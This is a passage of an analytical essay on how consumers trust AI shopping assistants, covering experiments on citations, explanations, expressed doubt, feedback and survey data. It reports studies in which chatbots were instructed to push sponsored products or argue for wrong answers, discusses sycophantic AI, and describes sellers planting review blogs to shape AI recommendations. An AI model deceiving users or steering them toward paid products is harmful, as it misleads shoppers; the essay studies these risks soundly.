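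Habits from search engines could have a similar effect. In a 2007 experiment, Bing Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements while the students used Google. For some students, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results. These students still favored links near the top, even though the more relevant ones were now further down. They seem to have trusted Google to put the best results first.

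Google now places its AI summaries where the top results used to be. One interviewee in the competition authority's study had not realized that AI wrote the summaries, but said she usually read one "if that's the first thing that I see in a search". The interviewers found that people saw the summaries as part of Google, not as a separate tool, and that many trusted Google after years of using it. In the regulators' survey, 40% of respondents had used generative AI without realizing it, mostly by reading these summaries. These respondents could not have been relying on a belief about AI, so habit is the better explanation for them.

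Whether the habit carries over to chatbots is less clear. Many of the interviewees trusted ChatGPT less than Google and used Google to check it. The few who compared chatbots with Google's AI summaries tended to trust the chatbots more. The interviewers also warn that people find it hard to say why they choose one tool over another, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

### Labelled adverts and unlabelled influence

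Chatbots now carry labelled adverts, and the business has grown fast since OpenAI's first tests in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, adverts were available in 89 countries by October 21, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, published at the end of August 2026, put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

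Shoppers are especially likely to see these adverts. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) describes a US test in which SE Ranking, a search-optimization company, sent 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Adverts appeared for roughly 25–30% of commercial queries in ChatGPT, about as often as in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to allow some health and finance adverts in August and had changed its advertising rules four times since March.

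Many people say that advertising would make them trust AI recommendations less, but many would accept it anyway. PSE Consulting surveyed 4,250 people in the UK, the US, France and Germany, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Of these, 40% said that advertising would reduce their trust in AI recommendations, including half of those aged 55 and over and a third of those under 35. Yet 43% would choose a free shopping assistant whose recommendations are influenced by advertising, and only 27% would pay for an impartial one. Those who chose the free assistant knew that it was not neutral and decided that neutrality was not worth the price. OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, so the free assistant in the survey is worse than what OpenAI says it offers.

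Labels also seem unlikely to protect people when the chatbot itself is promoting products. In another part of the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". People still chose a sponsored book 56% of the time, compared with 61% without the warning and labels, and the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers later told everyone which books were sponsored and offered them $1 instead of their book, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels. Some of them had apparently read the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

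*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split between belief and behavior outside shopping. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to side with them. Labels warning of this tendency made people rate the chatbot as slightly less objective, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. Telling people that an adviser is biased may therefore change their opinion of the adviser more than it changes what they do.

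An advert's label covers only what the advertiser bought from the platform. If ErgoChair commissioned review blogs and also bought an advert below the answer, the advert would be labelled but a recommendation based on the blogs would not. OpenAI might not know that anyone had paid for the blogs. The label might even make the answer above it look more independent by contrast, though none of these studies tested that.

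A chatbot's operator can also steer it directly, as the researchers did with the e-books. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. A recommendation looks the same to the reader whether it comes from the operator's instructions, planted reviews or a fair comparison.

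Some users do worry about influence through sources. A small group in the competition authority's interviews doubted that AI search results could ever be fully reliable, partly because sponsorship and advertising might bias their sources. Another interviewee avoided sponsored product reviews on social media because "they might be a bit biased". She can avoid them on TikTok because the posts are labelled and she chooses which ones to watch, but she may never see the label if an assistant draws on the same reviews.

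### Who takes the answer as neutral

In the Which? survey, 64% of frequent users of AI tools trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. But frequent users were also more likely to compare answers from different AI tools (36% against 11%). The survey cannot show whether using the tools builds trust or whether trusting people use them more.

The FCA survey classes about 21% of UK consumers as "uncritical" users, who use AI at least monthly and trust it to avoid misleading them or to admit what it does not know. Of these, 63% think AI tools provide reliable financial information or advice, compared with 27% of the regular users who lack that trust. Uncritical users are also more likely to believe they could complain if the advice went wrong. If anyone treats an AI answer as a neutral standard, this group probably does, although the survey did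 not report separately how often they check the answers.

The regulators' survey classed 18% of respondents as "Confident Embracers", who use AI for many tasks and mostly trust it. Only one in ten of them, or about 2% of everyone surveyed, said they did no checking at all.

Only a minority of people, perhaps a third to a half depending on the question, believe on reflection that no seller shaped the answer. Many more may suspect nothing during a conversation, since more than three-quarters of the people Salvi's chatbot tried to persuade noticed no bias. Many users seem to see an answer as a summary of many sources, but few trust it to be free of misleading information or clear about its gaps. People probably normally act on answers to routine questions without checking them, but do so less often for expensive purchases. Answers about cheap products that can be dangerous, such as phone chargers,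 may also go unchecked, because buyers decide whether to check mainly by what is at stake, and the price is easier to see than the risk.

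## Cues that raise trust whether or not the answer is right

Someone who doesn't check an answer about a phone charger has to judge it mostly by how it looks. A cue is a feature of an answer that people read as a sign of quality, such as a list of sources, a detailed explanation, a confident tone or a note that other users found it helpful. Relying on cues is often reasonable. For example, a table of test results in a printed buying guide usually means that someone ran the tests.

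A cue improves discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, only if it appears more often with right answers. An assistant can explain at length why to buy a particular carbon monoxide alarm, whether or not that alarm has a safety certificate. If it argues equally well for certified and uncertified alarms, its explanations make buyers more confident without improving their discrimination.

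### Links, labels and highlighting on identical text

Researchers can isolate a cue's effect by keeping the text of an answer fixed and changing only what surrounds it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 US adults and nine answers that Google's AI summaries had given in January 2024. Five of the answers were to questions about policy debates such as gun control and immigration, and the other four were to more general questions, such as how often adults need vaccines.

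Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups. One group saw the plain AI answers. A second saw the same text in the layout of an ordinary Google result and was told that no AI had written it. The other four saw the AI answers with one addition each: reference links, colored highlighting, a helpfulness score or a description of how AI search works. After each answer, people rated on a 7-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they found it. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

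| Comparison | Difference in trust (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search result, compared with plain AI answer | +0.04 |
| Reference links, compared with plain AI answer | +0.09 |
| One invalid link, compared with all links valid | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Highlighting, compared with plain AI answer | −0.16 |
| Orange highlighting only, compared with green and orange | −0.34 |
| Low helpfulness score, compared with high score | −0.21 |
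| Description of AI search, compared with plain AI answer | −0.01 (could be chance) |

These effects are small. The links, for instance, raised trust by about 1.5% of the scale's range.

People trusted the AI version slightly less than the ordinary search result, but the gap may be due to chance. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, about 27% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large. In their main calculation, they had treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. People were also 0.14 points less willing to share the AI version with a friend. That result and the effect of the links both held up in the reshuffling test.

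Li and Aral found that links raised trust in an answer about as much when one of them was invalid as when all were valid. The invalid link was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Someone who clicked a different link would have found nothing wrong, so people might still trust an answer less if all its links were bad.

Li and Aral's study accidentally produced a better example. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting *deflation*, and it cited an article on seven ways to do that. Links significantly raised trust in the answer despite this error. Li and Aral left the question out of their comparison of valid and invalid links because it had no valid version.

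Li and Aral's data don't quite support their further conclusion that highlighting the AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Participants learned that green highlighting meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colors and some had only orange, but none had only green. If each version made up about half of these answers, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colors together hardly changed it. The drop may also have been justified, because the researchers used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence.

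The helpfulness score is a clearer example of a cue that carries no information about the answer. Li and Aral randomly chose the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. People trusted answers with low scores less.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to shopping. Li and Aral chose questions about public affairs and say that results may differ for product searches. Participants only rated the answers and made no decisions, such as whether to spend money. The experiment also did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it shows that cues change trust but not whether they affect people's ability to tell them apart.

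### Explanations and fluent writing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

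| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

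Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Palod and colleagues found similar results with one-sided explanations of exam problems. Sources, by contrast, made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Assistants don't necessarily need to drop explanations and only show links. An explanation can be worth having when the assistant is usually right, even if it makes people accept more of its mistakes. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100 and people follow its answers at the rates in the table. They would make 58 good decisions out of 100 with the answer alone, 65 with sources, 66 with an explanation and 69 with both. Following every answer would give them 80. The rates come from unusually tricky questions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

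Explanations are more worrying when someone wants people to believe a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-type questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong and came with misleading explanations. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

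In about 65% of cases, people relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones, but they did so for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

The explanations may not have caused people's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave a reason for each question separately, and they presumably relied on the explanation mostly when they didn't know the answer, so they might have done no better without it. Fan and colleagues had no group that saw answers without explanations, so they can't tell whether the explanations made people's judgment worse. Either way, the explanation didn't make up for the missing knowledge. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point higher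 on hard questions than on easy ones. A shopper who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar product is probably more like the people facing the hard questions.

Fluent writing may add to the effect of an explanation, though none of these experiments varied fluency separately. If a person writes clearly and in detail about office chairs, that is some evidence that they know the subject, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that people without the time or knowledge to examine an explanation will inevitably judge it by surface features such as fluency.

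Developers often tune models on people's ratings of answers, which may make this worse because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, extra length did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Contradictions and expressed doubt

Cues that lower trust can be more useful. In the 2025 experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave it as about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was a sign that the answer was wrong. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

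That is a real improvement, but it comes from three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. Most people still followed the wrong answer, including on questions like the Brazil one, where they could see the numbers needed to reject it. A seller who wants to mislead people can also avoid contradictions.

An assistant can also express doubt directly. For an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could use other sources. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The researchers chose those answers at random, so the phrase was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

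Even so, people in this group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% of those who saw the same answers without the doubt. The doubt seems to have helped by sending people to other sources. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. When the AI was wrong, they got 52% of questions right if it expressed doubt and 44% if it didn't. When it was right, doubt lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points. So a cue that carries no information about whether an answer is right can still help people tell right answers from wrong ones, if it gets them to look for better evidence and that evidence is available.

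The exact wording probably matters too. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" raised accuracy only to 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. People who had no AI did best, at 74%, though the AI the others saw was wrong half the time.

An assistant that expresses doubt may also lose users. People who saw "I'm not sure" rated their wish to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expression of doubt. A company that compares versions of its assistant by how many people return could remove the phrases that helped users.

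Wording affects people's trust much more than that experiment suggests when they have little else to judge by. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the overall range is too large to be.

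People's sensitivity to how certain a model sounds would be useful if models sounded certain only when they were right. A simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which the wording matched the model's confidence, suggested this. Showing confidence as a number might also help. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence score helped people calibrate their trust in its estimates of house prices. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found models' own expressions of confidence and doubt to be poorly calibrated. An assistant that sounds certain about everything raises trust in its right and wrong answers alike.

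### Cues about selling

Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer, unlike the question of which office chair to buy. Shoppers also have a reason to look for signs that someone is trying to sell them something. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites Farmer and Harding (2026), who found that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product an AI recommends than for one a human recommends.

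A visible profit motive is a sensible reason to doubt an adviser's impartiality, but it is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. A shop that discloses its commission may still recommend the best chair. A manufacturer that secretly pays for reviews avoids distrust because readers can't see its motive. If people respond only to the motives they can see, they will most distrust the sellers who disclose them.

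Citations can make product advice seem less like a sales pitch. In the small usability test reported in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, one participant saw no agenda in the chatbot's answers and valued that its web reviews cited their sources. A second participant said they would check the chatbot's information against another source, but only the first few times.

### How many people open citations

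Citations can do more than raise trust, because readers can open a link and may find that the page contradicts the answer. A fluent paragraph alone gives them nothing to check. The 2025 experiment supports this view, since sources reduced the number of wrong answers people followed, but it is unclear how much of that benefit would carry over to ordinary use.

Most people don't open the links. Each of the 308 participants in that experiment had four questions with sources, but 189 never clicked on a source and only 45 clicked on one every time. Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any. When the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud, the figure was 64%, which suggests that being watched makes people more careful. Pew's records suggest that people click far less often in ordinary browsing.

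People also seem to report more checking than they do. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants said they had based 64–72% of their answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

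In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had no citations, one or five, and for some people the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

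Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that the quality of the citations mattered. After they adjusted for people's characteristics, valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13. The two studies may have differed because the random citations were more obviously wrong. Every link was irrelevant, whereas Li and Aral's answers had just one bad link each. People could also see where a link led by moving the mouse over it.

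People checked the citations for only 10% of the answers that had them. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But finding a random citation didn't make them trust the chatbot's next answers less. They seem to have treated it as a fault in that answer alone, even though it was evidence about the chatbot as a whole.

### What checking achieves

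Opening a source helps less than one might expect. When the AI was wrong, participants in the 2025 experiment who clicked on a source still went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time. They gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people both click more and answer better.

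This was under favorable conditions, because Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate. They warn that poor sources presumably wouldn't help, and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Opening a citation lets readers check whether the page supports what the assistant wrote, which is useful because assistants sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. But it shows whether the claim is true only if the page is reliable. In the 2025 experiment, 45 people wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it conflicted with the sources. One of them explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer," referring to the fictional AI in the experiment. Trusting the links over the assistant is a good policy when the assistant is wrong and the pages are right.

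Checking an answer against its cited pages fails when the assistant accurately repeats a page that a seller planted, because the two agree. None of these experiments tested that case. Suppose the assistant cites three of ErgoChair's ten commissioned review blogs. A careful shopper opens all three links and finds working pages about office chairs that rank ErgoChair first, as the assistant said. That shopper would probably be more confident in the answer than someone who never clicked.

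## Whether experience teaches people when to trust

A shopper who can't catch a planted recommendation by opening its links might still learn from what happens afterwards. People use assistants every day and on many subjects, so they run into mistakes. One might expect them to grow warier where they have seen mistakes and more relaxed where they haven't, until their trust roughly matches the assistant's reliability. For example, someone whose assistant twice gives the wrong opening hours for a shop might start phoning the shop first.

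The argument that experience teaches people when to trust AI answers assumes that they find out when an answer was wrong. They do if an assistant gives them the wrong opening hours, because they arrive to find the shop closed. But if it recommends the second-best office chair, nothing similar shows them that a better one was available.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in four experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of those questions with an adviser, in separate short text conversations, and could change their answers afterwards.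 The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth), and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the fourth experiment, some people talked to a human adviser instead.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

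| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (same students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (US adults), AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 (US adults), human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

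An assistant's track record mattered only when people got feedback. In Experiment 2, where people never saw the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong all four times did as well as one that had been right every time.

Experiment 3 was a stricter test because it assigned feedback at random and its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On that question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer when the assistant had a good record, and 21% did when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so the assistant's record made no detectable difference.

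The participants had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, but they then followed it into an error, so the 67% is not a success for them either. About half the people in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only one line that named an answer. That line changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for conversations, so a large part of the assistant's influence came from its arguments.

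Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. After seeing the assistant fail four times in a row, 61% still took its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance, even though the same people rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

### Where trust starts

People generally relied on the AI adviser heavily from the start, and less after they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. A second, unplanned comparison suggests that a good record does increase reliance.

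It is less clear that people trust an assistant before they have used one. Most of these participants had probably used ChatGPT or something similar for years, so their high initial trust may itself come from experience, which could have been good or misleading.

Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. This gap is less alarming than it sounds because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and in about half of their conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were also typically a quarter as long as the AI's. The result shows that a language model argues about physics more persuasively than a non-expert does. A human expert, such as a heating engineer advising on boilers, might do better.

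### How much the experiment's design explains

The design made it unusually hard to learn without feedback. The participant felt very sure about the first four questions but got two of them wrong. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and so did an adviser that was always wrong. Without feedback, the participant could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments.

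In ordinary life, an assistant that was always wrong would soon contradict something the user knew. Earlier experiments with human advisers, which Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people can learn about an adviser's quality without feedback when the advice is obviously wrong, such as dating the US constitution to 1450. Real assistants' errors are usually harder to spot, because the assistants are right most of the time and people mostly ask them about things they don't already know.

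Participants in Experiment 3 resisted false claims more often than true ones. During the first four conversations, the assistant without feedback persuaded 81% of those who disagreed when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet participants were no more suspicious of the assistant on the last question. Ding and colleagues likewise found that people who had found a random citation went on trusting the chatbot's next answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

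Resistance also depended on how confident people were in their own answer. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about one percentage point with people who were 50% sure, and about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. A buyer who knows little about mattresses is closer to the people who were 50% sure. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not resist better.

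There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to shopping. Participants earned nothing for being right, all five conversations took place in one sitting, and the participants who got no feedback were all students at a single university. Months of use might teach people what five conversations did not, but only if they got feedback during that time.

### What a purchase tells the buyer

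Economists classify purchases by how much feedback they give the buyer. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are hard to judge even after use. They gave the example of an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

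A charging cable's length is a search quality. Suppose an assistant recommends a cable that it describes as two metres long. The buyer can check the length on the product page and measure the cable when it arrives. If it is one metre long, the buyer knows the same day which statement was false. This is close to the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

A mattress is an experience good, and the feedback is slower and less clear. If an assistant recommends a firm one for a bad back and the back feels better six weeks later, the buyer can't be sure the mattress helped. They may also have started swimming, and back pain often eases by itself. Most people buy a mattress perhaps once in ten years, so the assistant that gave the advice will no longer exist by the time they have a second result to compare with the first.

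With a supplement, the feedback may be misleading or absent. People tend to try magnesium for sleep when they are sleeping unusually badly, so many would sleep better the following month without it. A buyer who credits the capsules for the improvement will also credit the assistant that recommended them. Buyers also can't tell whether the capsules contain the dose on the label without a laboratory test.

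One product can combine all three kinds of quality. A buyer can look up a carbon monoxide alarm's certificate before paying and find out at home whether the alarm is loud enough. But living with the alarm in a house without a leak doesn't show whether it would detect one, because a working alarm and a useless one would both stay silent for years.

People therefore learn from a skewed sample of an assistant's errors. Suppose a buyer asks for 100 recommendations, 50 about things that are easy to check and 50 about things that are hard to judge. The assistant gets five wrong in the first group and 15 in the second. The buyer discovers all five errors in the first group but only three in the second, and so knows of eight errors when there are 20. The buyer would also conclude that the assistant is slightly better on the things that are hard to judge, although it makes three times as many errors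 there. More experience of the same kind would make the buyer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

People seem to treat product types differently. In three experiments by Andria and De Angelis, consumers found an AI more credible than a human expert, and were more inclined to follow its recommendation, when the product was a search product. They showed no such difference for experience products. This pattern is sensible because a false claim about a search product is easy to catch. But the experiments measured intentions, and they don't show what people do with credence goods, where caution would help most.

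### The product the buyer never sees

Even from good feedback about a purchase, buyers learn little about the alternatives. Suppose the ErgoChair turns out to be comfortable. Its owner compares it with the old chair, which was terrible, and is pleased with the assistant. Another chair might have been just as comfortable for £100 less, but the owner hasn't tried it.

High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good advice. E-Commerce Times reported on a survey of 1,000 consumers for the software company Akeneo, in which 84% of those who had bought something on an AI recommendation reported a positive experience. Only 45% of all respondents had some trust in AI to suggest products accurately. These buyers may have been well advised, lucky or easily pleased, and we can't tell which from their satisfaction. A seller that manipulates AI answers to promote a decent but overpriced product will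 still leave most of its customers satisfied.

People also learn little from advice they reject. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers turned down about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggested. Some of these must have been plainly unsuitable, which gave shoppers some feedback. With the rest, shoppers never learned whether they had avoided a bad product or missed a good one.

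### Why frequent users trust AI more

In most surveys, people who use AI more also trust it more. Experience may have taught them that assistants are reliable, which would support the hopeful argument. But the pattern could also reflect selection, if people who already trust AI use it more, or habit, if frequent users stop checking because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

The FCA survey of UK bank customers offers a rough test. It listed 12 risks of AI in finance and counted how many worried each person a good deal. The average was 8.7 among people who use AI less than monthly, 7.6 among those who use it at least monthly and 7.4 among daily users. Daily users have many times more experience than monthly users but are hardly any less worried. The larger gap is between occasional and regular users, which selection easily explains because worried people avoid AI. Learning could explain it only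 if people learned most of what they would ever learn in their first few uses. However, the monthly and daily groups may overlap, which would make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

The survey also asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and something went wrong. The correct answer is that they have no formal route to redress in the UK.

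| Reply | Everyone | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: none of the listed protections applies | 40% | 39% |
| Chose at least one protection that doesn't exist | 21% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were no more likely to know the answer, but far fewer admitted that they didn't know. Using AI had evidently not corrected the mistaken belief that they were protected, perhaps because people discover they have no protection only when they lose money and try to complain. Selection may also play a part, since people who believe they are protected have more reason to use AI for their savings.

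Regular users also disagree about AI more than we would expect if regular use reliably taught people how far to trust it. The 1,114 "uncritical" regular users trust AI to admit ignorance or not to mislead them, and the 1,575 "critical" ones don't. Of the uncritical users, 51% would be likely to let an AI manage money on its own within limits they had set, compared with 21% of the critical users. They were also less worried about losing control of their money (42% against 57%) and more likely to think they could complain about bad advice (39% against 18%). However, the two groups may use AI for different things, and someone who asks only for recipes may have less reason to be critical.

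The evidence on whether frequent users check AI answers more is mixed. According to FashionUnited, a survey for Rithum, which sells e-commerce software, found that the heaviest users and people on high incomes were the most likely to act on AI recommendations without further research. But frequent users in the Which? survey compared answers from different tools more often than other users did. Both findings are self-reported, and the same person can check some answers and accept others unchecked.

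Surveys that ask people how their own trust has changed give more direct evidence. In one by the public relations firm Idea Grove, reported by RetailWire, 16% of shoppers trusted AI brand recommendations less than a year earlier, 52% felt no different, and about a third trusted them more. Assistants improved over that year, so some of the increase was probably justified. To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and see whether their trust rose on subjects where the assistant was accurate and fell on the others. Selection seems the safest explanation for at least part of the gap, because it doesn't assume that anyone learned from experience.

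### How shoppers react to an error they can see

Shoppers notice some failures. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025. Of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 62% said information from it had wasted their time, and 54% said they had to double-check all of it. But wasted time is among the easiest failures to notice, and a persuasive answer can lead shoppers to a mediocre product without wasting their time.

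When people recognize an error, their trust falls, which is consistent with the hopeful argument. In a study by Sayyed Khawar Abbas and colleagues, 590 consumers in 15 European countries read a short scenario in which an AI shopping assistant gave either accurate or invented product advice. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* that those who read the invented advice scored 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had fallen short of their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. Greater disappointment was associated with more checking, a lower opinion of the assistant's competence, and less intention to use it again or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the error itself had no significant effect on these intentions. They also showed a notice about the system to some participants at random,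 but it did not reduce the disappointment.

These were reactions to a story, and its readers evidently realized that the advice was wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors people don't notice.

People also judge advice by how things turned out, which depends on luck as well as accuracy. *AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) reports two experiments with travel itineraries from ChatGPT. In the first, with 1,004 people, false details made an itinerary seem less accurate, and therefore less useful and trustworthy, which lowered people's intention to follow it. In the second, with 241 people, a good outcome made them more willing to follow the advice than a bad one did, and a false detail with bad consequences lowered their willingness further. A traveller sent to a restaurant that doesn't exist may find a better one next door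 and think well of the assistant, while another may think less of it because bad weather spoiled a trip it had planned well.

Some people excuse the AI errors they see. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's comments on three kinds of mistake. Among comments on invented content, 18% expressed distrust, 20% made trust depend on the AI's future performance, and another 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes. Only 15% mentioned changing how they would use it. For ordinary factual errors, 12% blamed the user's own input or behavior. For biased answers, 40% called the error minor and 19% called it major. The comments weren't about shopping, and people may change their habits without saying so. But if shoppers are as forgiving of an answer that favors a seller, they won't learn much from spotting one.

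An error lowers people's trust in an AI assistant only if they hold the assistant responsible. In the Rithum survey of 1,046 British and American online shoppers, 58% said they blame the retailer or brand when an AI recommendation contains incorrect product information, according to ChannelX (2026). But when Forrester, a research firm, asked consumers who was at fault if a shopping task went wrong, the most common reply was the AI answer engine, named by more than two in five. The surveys asked about different failures, so both results may be right. Rithum also has a commercial reason to make brands worry about their product data.

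Someone who blames the assistant still has to work out whether it made honest errors or was instructed to mislead them. After Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues asked people how likely each explanation was. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructed deception. People knew this adviser was unreliable but couldn't tell incompetence from deception, although all its errors were deliberate.

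Many shoppers know that deception is possible. In the Idea Grove survey, 27% were in a group that suspected some brands had gamed the algorithm. Recognizing deception in a particular answer is harder, but shoppers need to do so to choose the right response. Asking again may correct a random mistake but probably won't correct a planted recommendation.

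## What agreement among sources proves

A shopper who can't tell whether a recommendation is mistaken or planted will often look for more sources that agree with it. This is usually sensible. If three magazines each test the ErgoChair and like it, their reviews are better evidence than one good review. If the three magazines copied one press release, the second and third articles add no evidence. And if the chair's maker paid for all three articles, together they may be weaker evidence than one honest review.

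### What makes a consensus false

A false consensus is agreement among sources that seem to confirm one another but are not independent. Sources are independent when they gathered their information separately, so an error in one need not carry over to the others. The claim in a false consensus can still be true, as when ten blogs copy a correct safety warning.

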